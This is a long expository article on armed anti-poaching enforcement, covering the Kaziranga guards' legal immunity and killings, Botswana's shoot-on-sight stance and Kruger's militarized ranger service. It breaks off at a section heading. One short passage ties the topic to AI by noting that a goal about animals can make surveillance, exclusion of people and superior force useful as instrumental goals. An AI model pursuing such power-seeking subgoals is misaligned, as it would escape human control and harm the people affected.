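# Armed rangers, anti-poaching surveillance and the growth of enforcement power in conservation

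## How protecting wildlife came to involve policing people

Anti-poaching enforcement aims to stop people from illegally killing wild animals or taking wild plants. Most of it happens in national parks and wildlife reserves, and rangers, the staff who patrol them, do most of it. Rangers also fight fires, teach and deal with visitors. But in much of Africa and parts of Asia many carry rifles, and over the past two decades governments and conservation organisations have given some of them military training, drones, camera networks and software that predicts where poachers will go. Some governments have also shielded rangers from prosecution when they shoot. The International Ranger Federation's *World Ranger Day 2026* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate of about 286,000 rangers worldwide.

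### Protected areas and who makes their rules

A protected area is land or water where law restricts use in order to conserve nature. In August 2026, the database Protected Planet listed 296,001 protected areas on land and inland waters, covering 17.36% of that surface. Protected areas covered 9.81% of the sea. Governments have pledged to raise coverage to 30% by 2030. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments and private conservation groups, warned in *World must act faster to protect 30% of the planet* (2024) that coverage on land would have to double to meet that target. If governments keep the pledge, many more people will live in or beside protected areas.

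The rules in protected areas vary greatly in how much they forbid. *Governance of Protected Areas* (Borrini-Feyerabend, Dudley and colleagues, 2013) sets out the categories that IUCN uses, which range from strict nature reserves, where managers limit even visits, to areas where low-level use of natural resources is one of the main aims. A herder could therefore break the law by grazing cattle in one protected area but graze them legally in another.

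Who sets the rules also varies. Often it is a national ministry or parks agency, which may delegate management to a non-governmental organisation. Private owners and companies run some areas, and Indigenous peoples and local communities declare and run others. Some areas are under shared management, where local people's influence ranges from slight to substantial. People living near a park under government or private control may have had no say in what counts as an offence there.

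### Who counts as a poacher

Poaching means taking wild animals or plants illegally, whether for international trade or for food. *Waging a war to save biodiversity* (Duffy, 2014) describes the usual distinction between commercial poachers and people who hunt for food. Commercial poachers typically work in organised groups, target valuable animals such as rhinos and elephants, and may carry firearms, GPS devices and mobile phones. People who hunt for food want small game such as antelope and mostly use traps and snares (loops of wire or cable).

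The commercial wildlife trade is lucrative. At its height, rhino horn cost more by weight than gold or cocaine, according to the geographer Elizabeth Lunstrum in *The Illegal Wildlife Trade-Green Militarization Nexus Provokes Unsustainable Environmental Conflict*. Criminal syndicates organise the trade, but they often recruit hunters from poor communities near the parks, who receive a small part of the profit and still earn far more than they could otherwise. Rangers sent to fight the syndicates therefore mostly meet these local recruits. Duffy and her co-authors reviewed the evidence for the British government and found that people had assumed that poverty causes poaching without proving it, as she explains in a commentary for the environmental news site Mongabay.

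Some of the people involved in poaching are not poor. Duffy reports strong evidence that South African ranch owners and vets colluded in it. When the price of live rhinos fell and the price of horn rose, an owner could let poachers kill a rhino, take a share of the horn money and buy a replacement at auction. Adding armed patrols does not address this kind of collusion.

Hunting for food has also become harder to distinguish from hunting for profit. In Central and West Africa, logging and mining companies have cut roads into remote forest, and traders now use those roads to carry wild meat to cities. A snare may feed one family or supply an urban market, and a ranger who finds it usually can't tell which.

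Gathering firewood and grazing cattle are even further removed from the rhino trade. They may damage habitat, but people can do them without intending to harm an animal. They can still be offences, because the rules of a protected area restrict the use of land as well as the killing of wildlife. In the strictest reserves, being there without permission can be an offence. Enforcement can therefore affect far more people, since few people near a park shoot rhinos but a great many may need fuel and pasture.

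### From game laws to shoot-on-sight orders

Duffy recounts how Britain's game laws gradually took hunting rights away from poorer people. Colonial authorities in Africa drew on the same tradition. They often outlawed snares and traps but left European sport hunting legal. The bans made criminals of people who kept hunting for food as they had before. Europeans portrayed their own hunting as sporting and humane and African methods as cruel. Early game wardens in British colonies were often former soldiers.

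Parks took land as well as hunting rights. In *Political Ecologies of Violence*, Duffy and Masse (2021) describe the founding of national parks, which often involved violent dispossession, as an integral part of colonial rule. The resulting model, known as fortress conservation, protects nature by excluding the people who live on or use the land. In her Mongabay piece, Duffy accepts that poaching is a crime but objects to treating wildlife law as neutral, because colonial governments wrote much of it to separate people from animals. This history helps explain why some neighbours of parks reject the rules, even if rhinos still need legal protection today.

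Armed enforcement continued after independence. In the 1970s and 1980s, demand for ivory in Europe, North America and East Asia led to the killing of so many elephants that emergency measures seemed reasonable. According to Duffy, Africa's elephant population fell from 1.3 million to 600,000 in twenty years, and Kenya's fell from 65,000 in 1979 to 17,000 in 1989. In 1987 President Mugabe of Zimbabwe authorised his parks department to shoot rhino poachers to kill. The next year President Moi of Kenya approved a shoot-on-sight policy, which allows rangers to fire on suspected poachers without first being attacked or attempting an arrest. In 1989 Tanzania's Operation Uhai removed suspected poachers from the parks and surrounding communities.

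Armies did not always protect wildlife. In 1995, South Africa appointed a commission of inquiry under Justice Kumleben. It found that the apartheid-era defence force had sold ivory to finance rebel groups in neighbouring countries, and that military intelligence was heavily involved in selling tusks from Angola between 1978 and 1986.

During the 1990s, conservation organisations increasingly favoured programmes that involved local people in managing wildlife, but armed enforcement continued. Duffy reports that park staff trained by South African mercenaries were implicated in 300 murders, 325 disappearances and 250 rapes in Malawi's Liwonde National Park between 1998 and 2000. Her figures come from a single scholar, and "implicated" does not mean convicted, so they are best read as serious allegations.

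### The surge after 2008

Poaching for international trade rose sharply from about 2008. In South Africa, which has more rhinos than any other country, poachers killed 13 rhinos in 2007 and 1,215 in 2014, by Lunstrum's figures. Duffy, St John and Buscher (2015) note in *The militarization of anti-poaching* that 46 countries signed the London Declaration on the illegal wildlife trade in February 2014, while calls for a more forceful response grew.

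Soldiers and military methods entered conservation in several ways. South Africa deployed troops alongside rangers. Cameroon's president sent special forces to protect elephants, and the conservation organisation WWF congratulated him for it in 2012. Private security companies were already selling their services in South Africa, where veterans of the apartheid-era army moved into anti-poaching work from the mid-1990s. These companies brought weapons and fieldcraft, and through training they passed on military ideas about what a ranger's job is.

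Lunstrum argues that conservation organisations, chronically short of money, deliberately presented poaching as a security threat and gained support from foreign governments, philanthropists and defence companies. Google also granted WWF more than $5 million to develop drones and camera traps (unattended cameras triggered by movement or heat) for detecting poachers. Part of the case for this spending was that poaching funds terrorist groups, a claim Lunstrum calls largely unsubstantiated. The claim that organised crime is involved has much better support. *African and Asian Rhinoceroses* (Ferreira, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the secretariat of the international treaty on wildlife trade, lists organised, well-armed trafficking networks, corruption and slow prosecutions among the main obstacles to protecting rhinos in Africa.

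Lunstrum calls the change green militarization, meaning the use of military and paramilitary personnel, training, technology and partnerships in conservation. Scholars dispute whether it works and how much harm it does, and Duffy, Massé and colleagues (2019) argue that its proponents have given too little attention to the long-term harm.

Rhino poaching has since fallen far below its peak. Ferreira and colleagues count 516 rhinos poached across Africa in 2024, or 2.15% of the population, the lowest rate since 2011. They estimate that the population would hold steady at a poaching rate of 3.5%. Poachers killed 352 rhinos in South Africa in 2025, down from 420 the year before, according to the South African Government's *Minister Willie Aucamp on 16% decline in rhino poaching*. The Mail & Guardian's *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (2026) reports 230 killed in the first eight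 months of 2026, against 248 in the same period of 2025, and a national population of at least 15,096. These totals can't show how much of the decline enforcement caused, because managers were also sawing the horns off living rhinos over the same period.

### The parts of enforcement power

Enforcement power is the ability to make people obey conservation rules: to watch, stop, search, detain, evict, injure or kill them. It has five parts, and a ranger force can gain one without the others.

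- Legal authority is what the law allows rangers to do, from checking a permit to opening fire. Kenya enlarged its rhino force by more than a quarter in 2011 by turning scouts on private land into police reservists, which gave private guards an official police role.
- Weapons include rifles and helicopters, along with the soldiers or contractors who come with them.
- Information is knowledge of where people are and what they are doing. It comes from patrol records, cameras, drones and informers. South Africa has offered 100,000 rand for a tip that leads to an arrest and a million for one that leads to the conviction of a gang's leader. Managers can also collect it on their own staff: at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park they gave every law-enforcement employee a polygraph test.
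- Money pays for wages, fuel and equipment. It matters who supplies it, since a foreign donor or a company can keep a force going that local taxpayers would not, and can also threaten to stop.
- Freedom from outside review is the extent to which rangers and their managers can act without a court, an independent investigator, a journalist or a funder being able to examine what they did and impose consequences. Immunity laws increase it. So do remoteness and poor records.

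The parts of enforcement interact. Rangers who are immune from prosecution can use their rifles in situations where they would otherwise risk being charged. A map that predicts poaching helps prevent it only if someone has the authority and the vehicles to act on it.

### The danger to rangers

Supporters of armed enforcement point out that rangers meet heavily armed people on patrol and must be able to defend themselves. In a press release for World Ranger Day 2026, the International Ranger Federation reported the deaths of 147 rangers in 40 countries between 2025 and 2026. Homicide was the leading cause at 29% (about 43 deaths), followed by attacks by wild animals at 22% (about 32). The federation's earlier lists, each covering the twelve months to the end of May, show no clear trend, with 148 names in the *2023 Roll of Honour* (2023), 140 in the *2024 Roll of Honour* (2024) and 174 in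 the *2025 Roll of Honour* (2025). Among some 286,000 rangers, these figures amount to very roughly one death on duty a year for every 2,000.

The true rate is probably higher, because the federation lists only deaths it has verified and says the actual number is likely to be much larger. *Conservation Casualties* (Galliers, Cole and colleagues, 2022) used the same records for 2006 to 2021 and explains why they are incomplete. Reliable information from China, Russia and parts of Central Asia and the Caribbean is hard to get, many early deaths went unrecorded, and some employers may have concealed deaths. The study recorded 2,351 deaths and analysed 1,535, of which 648 (42.2%) were homicides or other criminal killings. The smaller share of homicides in the 2026 figures might be an improvement, or it might only reflect which deaths the federation learned of.

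Militias and rebels, rather than poachers, committed some of those 648 killings. In 2020, suspected rebels killed 12 rangers in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Over the sixteen years, transport accidents killed another 239 rangers and wild animals killed 209, more than half of them in elephant attacks. Galliers and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of rangers had training in basic first aid and emergency skills, so medical measures are probably among the cheapest ways to save rangers' lives.

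No comparable list exists for the people rangers kill. Lunstrum estimates that hundreds of suspected illegal hunters were shot dead in the decade before she wrote. Duffy says in her Mongabay commentary that nobody knows the total because nobody has thought those deaths worth recording.

### Why the record comes up in discussions of AI

A goal that concerns only animals, such as keeping rhinos alive, can make it useful to know where people are, keep them out of certain places and have more force available than they do. AI researchers call such aims instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve its final goal. The animals' interests can also serve as a moral argument for force. Duffy discusses the political theorist Robyn Eckersley, who asks whether the international community should stand by while people kill the last mountain gorillas. Eckersley argues that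 if protecting other species is an international legal duty, there is a moral case for sending a UN-backed force to do it.

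## Kaziranga: rangers with legal protection to shoot

Kaziranga National Park lies on the floodplain of the Brahmaputra river in Assam, in north-eastern India. About two-thirds of the world's one-horned rhinos live there, which makes it a major conservation success. Its guards have shot dead roughly a hundred people since the mid-1990s, and since 2010 a state order has made it very hard to prosecute guards for such killings.

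Around 50,000 farms surround the park, according to *A Chronicle of Law Implementation in Environmental Conflicts* by Smadja, who carried out surveys there between 2006 and 2013. Since 1977 the state has extended the park in stages, from 434 to 884 square kilometres. The extensions took in river islands where people grazed buffalo, fished and collected firewood, and those who continued to do so became trespassers. Officials have tended to assume that anyone found inside the park has come for a rhino, which is risky because people may be there for these other reasons.

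### What the 2010 order does

Section 197 of India's Code of Criminal Procedure protects officials from prosecution for things they did on duty. Under one part of it, no court may take up a case against a soldier for an act in the line of duty without the government's prior consent. *The Code of Criminal Procedure (Assam) (Amendment) Act, 1980* lets the state government extend that protection to other public servants by issuing a notification.

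The government used this power for its forest staff on 14 July 2010 (University of Arizona, *Kaziranga National Park (KNP) and Tiger Reserve*). The notification covers every rank from the head of the forest service down to the game-watcher, and describes them all as "charged with maintenance of public order relating to forest and wildlife protection" (quoted in Kashyap, 2017, *The rhino sleeps tonight*, Indian Express). In effect, it put guards on the same legal footing as soldiers. It applied both inside and outside the parks (Godbole, 2010, *Assam forest staff to get firearms*).

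Officials had a reasonable argument for this protection. Assam's chief conservator of forests said in 2010 that his staff had been carrying guns on the goodwill of the administration, and that the police could arrest any of them for firing one on duty. One armed unit had a firmer basis, since the State of Assam's *Assam Forest Protection Force Act, 1986* (1987) includes a section on the power to use firearms. M. K. Yadava, a former director of the park, told Kashyap that guards had been afraid they would lose their jobs if they shot, and that poachers knew it. A guard might earn as little as 5,200 rupees, and few people on that wage could afford to be arrested, even if they were later cleared.

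After a fatal shooting, an executive magistrate, a local administrator with some legal powers, is supposed to hold an inquiry into whether the guard used excessive force. The magistrate sends the report to the head of the district administration. A court can consider charges against the guard only after the government gives permission. Satyendra Singh, the park's director in 2017, told Kashyap that an inquiry must have followed every shooting, and that he didn't know of one that had gone against a guard.

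The state of Odisha issued a similar order under the same section in July 2023, the environmental magazine Down To Earth reported. Criminal proceedings there start only if an inquiry finds the shooting unwarranted and excessive and the state government accepts the findings, according to The Hans India's *Odisha govt gives protection to forest officials for firearm use*.

The 2010 order changes what a guard can expect to happen to him after a shooting, but it does not instruct him to shoot suspects on sight. WWF relied on this distinction in 2017, when it described the order as a special prosecution process and said that guards "found guilty" had no immunity. That description is accurate but incomplete, because no court can find a guard guilty until the government lets the case begin, and the state had issued the order to make guards less afraid to fire.

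### The BBC's findings and the director's denial

In February 2017 the BBC broadcast *Killing for Conservation*, a film by its South Asia correspondent Justin Rowlatt. Its most damaging evidence was an interview with a guard called Advesh, who said guards had orders to shoot poachers "or any people during the night". Rowlatt also read from a report in which a former director of the park wrote that a suspect "must obey or be killed".

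Singh rejected all this in an interview with Malhotra (2017), *Director Of Kaziranga Rejects Claims Made By BBC*. "How can a democratic government give an order like this?" he asked. He said that guards try to make an arrest and shoot only when poachers open fire, and that the BBC had confused legal immunity with a shoot-on-sight policy. He also said that someone had told the guard what to say.

Singh may well be right that no written order existed. Indian officials seem to regard such orders as unacceptable. The acting director of Corbett National Park, in another state, lost his post in 2017 after reportedly issuing one. But guards can shoot on sight without a written order if their superiors tolerate it, and some of what officials told Kashyap fits Advesh's story better than it fits the denial. Singh said that anyone in the park who was not a guard could only have come to kill a rhino.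 Assam's forest minister said that staff "definitely feels encouraged" by their special powers. A guard named Tapan Gogoi said, with some pride, that he had killed four poachers.

Mona Bora, a local man, told the BBC that guards had tortured him with electric shocks because they suspected him of smuggling bullets. Singh denied the shocks but told Malhotra, "When we question somebody, we slap them a couple of times, that's all."

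The government's response made outside scrutiny harder. The environment ministry called the film "grossly erroneous". With the National Tiger Conservation Authority, a government body, it sought to blacklist Rowlatt and ban the BBC from filming in any tiger reserve for five years, according to India Today's *Blood In The Marshes* (2017). The University of Arizona reports that the ban went ahead.

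The courts might have been a check instead. Assam's forest minister argued that if guards had killed an innocent person, the Gauhati High Court or the state human rights commission would have taken up the case unprompted. The court did open a case about Kaziranga on its own initiative in 2012, but in response to newspaper stories about dead rhinos. In a March 2014 order, reproduced in *In re Kaziranga National Park*, the judges wrote that poaching must stop "at any cost". In July 2015 they ordered the eviction of settlers from two villages where, according to counsel, 305 families lived. Two people died when the state carried out an eviction in September 2016. Villagers had some reason to doubt that the court would side with them if they complained.

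### How many people the guards killed

Nobody has published a complete list. The main counts come from the park's management and from journalists, and they cover different periods.

| Period | People killed | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2013 | 60 | Kashyap |
| 2014 | 22 | Singh, the park's director |
| 2015 | 23 | Singh |
| 2016 | 5 | Singh |
| Nine years before the film | 96 | The BBC, as the University of Arizona reports it |
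| Twenty years before the film | 106 | The BBC |

These figures are more consistent than they might seem. Kashyap's 60 and Singh's 50 add up to 110 deaths over 21 years, close to the BBC's 106 over 20. If the figure of 96 for the last nine years is also right, guards killed about one person a year until 2007, about eight a year from then until 2013, and more than twenty a year in 2014 and 2015. Smadja's estimate of five to ten a year up to 2013 agrees with the rate for the middle period. On these numbers, killings had begun to increase before the 2010 order, and the biggest increase came about four years after it, so the order was probably only one of the causes.

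The actual total is probably higher. Kashyap describes a student, Sanjib Doley, whose family found his bullet-ridden body in a hospital morgue in November 2016. His name did not appear on the park's list of poachers killed.

The film's most quoted comparison is that guards killed 23 people in 2015 while poachers killed 17 rhinos, as The Logical Indian's *The Kaziranga Debate* (2017) reports. Some accounts give 16 rhinos, a difference too small to affect the comparison. But from 2014 to 2016, guards killed 50 people and poachers killed at least 60 rhinos, so human deaths exceeded rhino deaths in 2015 but not over the three years together.

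Kashyap reports that poachers had shot dead only one person defending the area in the 112 years since it was first protected. He was Janak Deori, a 27-year-old police constable killed in 2015. Ambushes do kill people on both sides, as the wildlife writer Prerna Singh Bindra told Malhotra, but the ratio of deaths is more than a hundred to one.

### Who the dead were

Singh told Kashyap that all 50 people killed in those three years were "indeed poachers". But the authorities had not identified 37 of them. Singh argued that nobody had claimed the bodies, and that the families of innocent men would have gone to court. He thought most of the 37 came from the neighbouring states of Nagaland and Manipur.

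This is weak evidence, because a family a few hundred kilometres away may never learn where a son died, and one that does may not want to present itself to the police as a poacher's relatives. The families who did complain achieved little. Sanjib Doley's brother had received no reply to his written complaint. In the summer of 2010, shortly before the immunity order, guards killed a minor named Rahul Kutum and three others. The police complaint named two forest officers, but no action followed, and the police closed the file in February 2012.

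The death of Haren Doley (Horen in some accounts) is one of the better documented. He was a student of 20 or 22 who carved wooden rhinos to sell to tourists. According to the park's report, guards killed him near an anti-poaching camp on 22 June 2014 and recovered a rifle and three rounds. His uncle told Kashyap that three days earlier a park officer who had bought Doley's carvings had telephoned and asked to see him. The family learned of his death from police photographs of dead poachers. Barbora visited the family for *Riding the Rhino* (2017) and could find no way to prove or disprove that Doley had been involved in poaching. He compares the case to deaths in the 1990s, when the Indian army was fighting separatist rebels in Assam. Soldiers reported killing insurgents in "encounters", many of which human rights groups suspected were staged. Barbora argues that the impunity of that campaign,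 which the army had named Operation Rhino, later passed to the forest guards.

In other cases the victim was almost certainly harmless. In December 2013 guards shot a young villager with learning disabilities who had gone into the forest to look for his cows, The Logical Indian reports. The University of Arizona names the man guards killed that month as Gaonburha Kealing and says his death led to protests by tribal groups and student unions. The park has no clearly marked boundary, so he may not have known he had crossed it.

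At about seven one evening in July 2016, a guard shot seven-year-old Akash Orang, who was on his way home from a shop. Pellets hit him in both legs. Singh said two guards were driving a stray rhino and her calf back towards the park when one of them fired by accident. The forest department paid for the boy's treatment and issued a cheque for 200,000 rupees, which his father had not managed to bank because Akash had no birth certificate. The police arrested the guard at once, so an arrest after a shooting was possible despite the order, at least when nobody could describe the victim as a poacher.

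### What happened to the rhinos

Kaziranga had about 40 rhinos in 1905. Smadja reports 1,855 in 2006 and 2,401 in 2015. In *India's militant rhino protectors are challenging traditional views of how conservation works*, Vira points out that the animals flourished while rhino numbers plummeted elsewhere. He regards the park as a remarkable success with considerable drawbacks.

In 2006, four years before the immunity order and before the years of heavy shooting, Kaziranga already had more than three-quarters as many rhinos as it would have in 2015. A century of legal protection, more land and regular patrols had produced most of the recovery, at a time when guards killed far fewer people and had no special immunity. Some of those patrols were armed and some guards did kill people, so this history doesn't show that rhinos would have been safe without weapons.

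Poaching also got worse after the order. By Kashyap's figures, poachers killed 98 rhinos between 1996 and 2009, or seven a year, and 114 over the next seven years, or about sixteen a year. Smadja's figures are higher but show a similar rise, from about ten a year in the decade to 2011 to more than 25 a year afterwards. The state had introduced immunity in response to a rise in poaching that began in 2007, and losses might have been greater without it, so these figures don't show that immunity caused poaching.

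Even then, poachers were killing only about 1% of the park's rhinos each year, by Smadja's higher figures. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that an African rhino population would hold steady if poachers killed 3.5% a year. Indian rhinos may breed at a different rate, but Kaziranga's do not seem to have been close to being wiped out when the guards were killing twenty people a year.

Poaching has fallen sharply in recent years. A former director had said that a year without any was next to impossible, and Down To Earth's *Curse of the horn* found only one such year, 1977, in the records since 1974. The Assam government reported no poaching anywhere in the state in 2022. In October 2025 IUCN's *Kaziranga National Park* (2025) rated the park's outlook "good with some concerns". Supporters of the guards can reasonably claim some credit for this, but it is hard to know how much is due to the shooting,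 because deaths had already fallen to five by 2016.

### Deterrence

The economic argument for shooting poachers assumes that a person considering a crime compares the gain with the expected punishment, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the penalty. If a park is too large or too poor to catch many poachers, it has to make the penalty very severe to deter them. Kent Messer made a case along these lines for shoot-on-sight policies in *Ecological Economics* in 2010.

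Kaziranga is close to the situation the formula describes. A hunter there received about 100,000 rupees (1,500 dollars) for a horn, according to Smadja, and bail cost 50,000. If one trip in fifty ended in arrest, the expected cost of bail would be 1,000 rupees a trip, a hundredth of the price of a horn. Arrest alone would have to cost the hunter more than five million rupees to outweigh the gain. Assam had raised the maximum sentence for poaching to life in prison, but the activist Rohit Choudhury found from official replies that none of the 243 people arrested for poaching between 2009 and 2013 had been convicted. Hunters therefore faced little punishment from the courts, but the risk of being killed didn't depend on a conviction.

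But the formula assumes that hunters know the risk. In *Wars over Wildlife*, Dickman, Johnson and colleagues (2020) report one author's observation that poaching syndicates on the border between Mozambique and South Africa had little or no idea what rules the rangers there followed. The formula also assumes that hunters can afford to stop. The poachers whom Smadja met mostly belonged to the Mising, a community that floods and park extensions had displaced several times. After an arrest, they needed money for bail and about 1,000 rupees a month to attend court every fortnight. She thought it obvious that they would poach again to pay for this.

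A very severe penalty can also make encounters more dangerous. A hunter who expects the guards to kill him whatever he does has no reason to surrender and a good reason to fire first. If guards shoot at anyone they see at night, a man fetching his cows runs the same risk as a poacher. The traffickers run none of this risk. Smadja reports that a three-kilogram horn could fetch 300,000 dollars abroad. The poacher received about half of one per cent of that, so the traffickers could afford to recruit another when he died. Dickman and colleagues cite one South African study that found no deterrent effect from armed rangers.

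### Self-defence and the defence of animals

Guards at Kaziranga have a dangerous job. Poachers tend to come between eight and eleven at night, in marshland where tall grass hides everyone. Some have carried Kalashnikov-type rifles, while guards had old bolt-action rifles and shotguns. In 2014, government auditors found that 69 of the 229 front-line staff they looked at were over fifty. The park put up eight camera towers, but by 2017 the cameras had not led to the capture of any intruders, so guards still had to find armed men in the dark on foot. They can't be expected to wait until a poacher aims at them before they shoot.

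All of this supports a right to shoot back, but not a right to shoot someone who poses no threat, which is the part of a shoot-on-sight policy that needs defending. Dickman and colleagues point out that self-defence justifies killing only when there is no other means of defence, and that officials seldom report shootings in enough detail for anyone to judge whether that was the case. The single death on the state's side at Kaziranga does not disprove the official account, since guards who know the ground may win most gunfights. But it would be surprising if genuine exchanges of fire had killed more than a hundred people and only one on the state's side.

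Another defence is that guards are protecting the rhino. Most people accept that a bystander may use force to save an innocent person from a killer, and someone who places great value on animals' lives might accept the same for saving an animal. Dickman and colleagues accept protecting such animals as a just cause. Whether this justifies killing a person depends on proportionality, meaning whether the good done outweighs the harm. The case would be much stronger for the last ten animals of a species than for one animal in a growing population of 2,400.

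Messer answered by adding up benefits. Many people around the world gain something from knowing that a species survives, even if they never see it, and he thought the total over future generations was probably greater than the harm to the poachers who die. But this calculation leaves out guilt. If enough small benefits can outweigh a poacher's death, they can also outweigh the death of a villager looking for cattle. To justify killing only the poacher, a defender has to argue that he made himself liable to be shot by what he chose to do. That is reasonable for a known poacher, but trials exist to establish whether someone is a poacher, and a suspect shot at night doesn't get one. India does not execute people for poaching, so guards who shoot a suspect impose a worse penalty than a court could have imposed if it had convicted him.

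Some people around the park are bitter about how officials weigh people against animals. The family of someone killed by an elephant is supposed to receive 100,000 rupees, the same amount a trafficker pays a hunter for a rhino horn. Smadja found that families rarely got it.

### The comparison with war, and Botswana

The usual justification for killing a suspect who is not threatening anyone and has had no trial is that the situation is a war, in which soldiers may shoot enemy combatants without waiting to be attacked. Mogomotsi and Madigele made this argument for Botswana in a 2017 paper that Dickman and colleagues quote. They wrote that "parks are war zones" and that the rules of war should apply there, and described the country's anti-poaching campaign as a just war that legitimised shooting on sight.

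The argument fits Botswana better than Assam because Botswana's army takes part directly in anti-poaching work. Soldiers have a chain of command and training in the use of force, and they sometimes meet armed groups from abroad that are unlikely to submit to arrest. In March 2020 a soldier and a suspected poacher died in a clash on Chief's Island in the Okavango Delta, and the army's commander said it showed that poachers "continue to declare war" on his men.

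Dickman and colleagues tested the comparison with war against just war theory, using rhino poaching in South Africa as their example. Under this theory, a war is justified only if those who wage it have a just cause, the right intentions and proper authority, declare it publicly, do more good than harm, are likely to succeed, and have tried everything else. The researchers thought the campaign against poaching could meet the conditions on cause, intention and authority. But no government had announced its policy clearly enough for poachers to know what they faced, the evidence of success was poor, and other methods remained. They concluded that the methods of war were not justified in South Africa, and suspected the same of most other places where rangers shoot on sight. Their case is not conclusive, because part of it rests on what one author had seen.

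Kaziranga does badly on the condition that force be a last resort. Kashyap's interviewees described ordinary failings behind the lack of convictions: officers prepared weak charge sheets, guards could not get leave or expenses to appear in court, and nobody preserved the scene of a killing or collected fingerprints. Fixing these problems would cost less than maintaining a force of armed guards. The state had also neglected gentler methods. In 2010 elders in Haren Doley's village persuaded young men who hunted for game to hand in their home-made guns, in the hope that the forest department would drop the cases against them and perhaps give them work. Barbora found that the department gave them no jobs and left many of the cases open, and that officers picked up many of the men for questioning every time an animal died. Most had since left the area. *Participatory security as form of control*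 (2024) argues that community schemes around the park indirectly control people's lives, and this episode looks like an example.

Even in war, armies have to distinguish combatants from civilians, and being in a particular place doesn't make someone a combatant. A rule that made anyone in the park at night a target would be unlawful in most wars.

In 2018 Botswana's government withdrew military weapons from its wildlife department's staff, which left the army with most of the armed work. In November 2020 soldiers shot dead three Namibian brothers and their cousin on the Chobe River, on the border with Namibia. The army said the men were poachers, and their relatives said they were fishing. As at Kaziranga, the main account of what the victims had been doing came from the people who shot them. The families around Kaziranga had to take their complaints to the state that had granted the guards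 immunity, but the Namibian victims' own government could demand an explanation from Botswana, and a joint inquiry by the two countries followed.

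## Kruger: soldiers, helicopters and the dispute over green militarization

Kruger National Park in South Africa covers almost two million hectares, about the size of Wales, and its whole eastern edge borders Mozambique. Lunstrum (2014), in *Green Militarization*, reports that South Africa had 73% of the world's rhinos and that well over half of those lived in Kruger. Poachers killed 606 rhinos there in 2013. The park has become the standard example of green militarization, partly because Lunstrum coined the term in a study of it and partly because the general in charge of its rangers published a rebuttal.

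### How a general rebuilt the ranger service

In 2012 South African National Parks (SANParks), the agency that runs Kruger, set up a unit to deal with rhino poaching. It hired Johan Jooste, a retired major general who had served in apartheid South Africa's border war, to lead the unit. In Hübschle's (2017) *Interview with Major General Johan Jooste (Retired)*, he said the park's job was almost to buy time until measures further along the supply chain took effect. He wanted to "clear the park from the outside", which meant working on the countries that buy horn, the trafficking networks and the villages that supply hunters, while rangers kept as many rhinos alive as they could.

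Rangers who had driven around the park now walked in it for up to a week at a time, carrying rifles, night-vision goggles, camera traps and sensors. By Jooste's estimate, law enforcement rose from 10% of their work to 90%. *An Appraisal of Green Militarization to Protect Rhinoceroses in Kruger National Park* (Jooste and Ferreira, 2018), which he wrote with the agency's large-mammal ecologist, says that the number of rangers rose from 250 to 400 after 2013. The park also brought in dogs and opened a joint operations centre to direct patrols, investigations and arrests.

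Helicopters mattered because a poacher can take a rhino's horn in a few minutes. Cutting out an elephant's tusks takes longer, so in the 1980s rangers who heard a shot had time to creep up on the poachers. A rhino horn also weighs about four kilograms, so a man can run with several in a backpack. Lunstrum calculated that Kruger had about one ranger for every 4,000 hectares, so rangers on foot would seldom arrive in time.

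Arms companies supplied equipment. *Linking Green Militarization and Critical Military Studies* (Massé, Lunstrum and Holterman, 2017) describes surveillance and pursuit aircraft from the Paramount Group, and grenade launchers that the manufacturer Milkor handed over in 2016. The launchers were meant to flush people out of the bush so that rangers could arrest them.

Several hundred soldiers patrolled with the rangers as part of a national operation to secure South Africa's land borders. In the 1980s, the apartheid-era army had built bases in the park and electrified stretches of the fence to stop anti-apartheid activists and Mozambican refugees from crossing. The rangers became a paramilitary force in the same decade to fight elephant poachers, so Jooste was expanding militarization that had already begun.

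He told Hübschle that soldiers' conventional training was a poor match for this work. *An unwinnable war*, a critical chapter on the campaign, agrees that soldiers were not the most effective at managing the territory. Jooste and Ferreira say that the government reassigned too few troops for this kind of militarization to have really happened in Kruger. But a few hundred soldiers is a large number compared with 400 rangers, even if it may be a small share of a national army.

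Poachers who got back over the fence into Mozambique were usually safe, because rangers could not follow them and, when Lunstrum wrote, the two countries had no extradition treaty. Some South Africans demanded a right of hot pursuit. Jooste refused, preferring to hand operations over to his Mozambican counterparts at the boundary. He said that 75% of Kruger's poaching came from Mozambique in 2013–14 and less than 30% by 2017, which he called a success for patient cooperation. The drop also meant that most of the remaining suspects now lived on the South African side, among the two million or more people west of the park.

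### Methods from counter-insurgency

In counter-insurgency, an army fighting rebels who live among civilians tries to identify the rebels, separate them from the people who shelter them, and win those people over. Massé and colleagues, who spent more than six months with anti-poaching units in the Mozambican borderlands, found most of these elements in the region's conservation work. Rangers trained in covert operations, ambushes and intelligence gathering. Conservation agencies also offered development projects to win "hearts and minds", so that villagers would not take up poaching. *Why we must question the militarisation of conservation* (Duffy, Massé and colleagues, 2019) adds informer networks and raids on homes, along with favours such as piped water and game meat for schools.

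Armies fighting rebels have often moved whole villages, and something similar happened in Mozambique's Limpopo National Park, which adjoins Kruger. The plan to move communities out of the park was made before the poaching crisis and for other reasons, but Mozambican officials told Massé and colleagues that poaching had made it more urgent.

SANParks also borrowed vocabulary. According to Massé and colleagues, it used "neutralization" for both arresting poachers and killing them, so readers can't tell from a total of neutralized poachers how many were killed.

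Jooste described his structure as paramilitary, not military. About six months before the interview, SANParks and its partners had decided to stop sponsored military trainers from teaching rangers, although the training was free. "I don't need snipers," he said. He added that his organisation had toned down its talk of a war on poaching because it did not help public perceptions. Other officials used harsher language. The official who accepted Milkor's grenade launchers said that the state had "no choice but to conquer this war", and in 2018 the agency's chief operating officer said poachers were "selling their soul to the devil", according to an opinion article in Daily Maverick (2025).

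The intelligence work was also threatened by suspected corruption among park staff. Jooste introduced compulsory lie-detector tests and said that few staff were corrupt. But Daily Maverick's *Kruger Park ensnared in corruption linked to criminal syndicates* (2023) reports that senior park officials gave the researcher Julian Rademeyer an estimate of at least 40% of law-enforcement employees. In one southern section, he found that 14 of the 20 rangers had links to poaching networks. Neither figure is a count of convictions, but if they are even roughly right, some of the information the park paid for was reaching the people it was trying to catch.

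### How many suspects died

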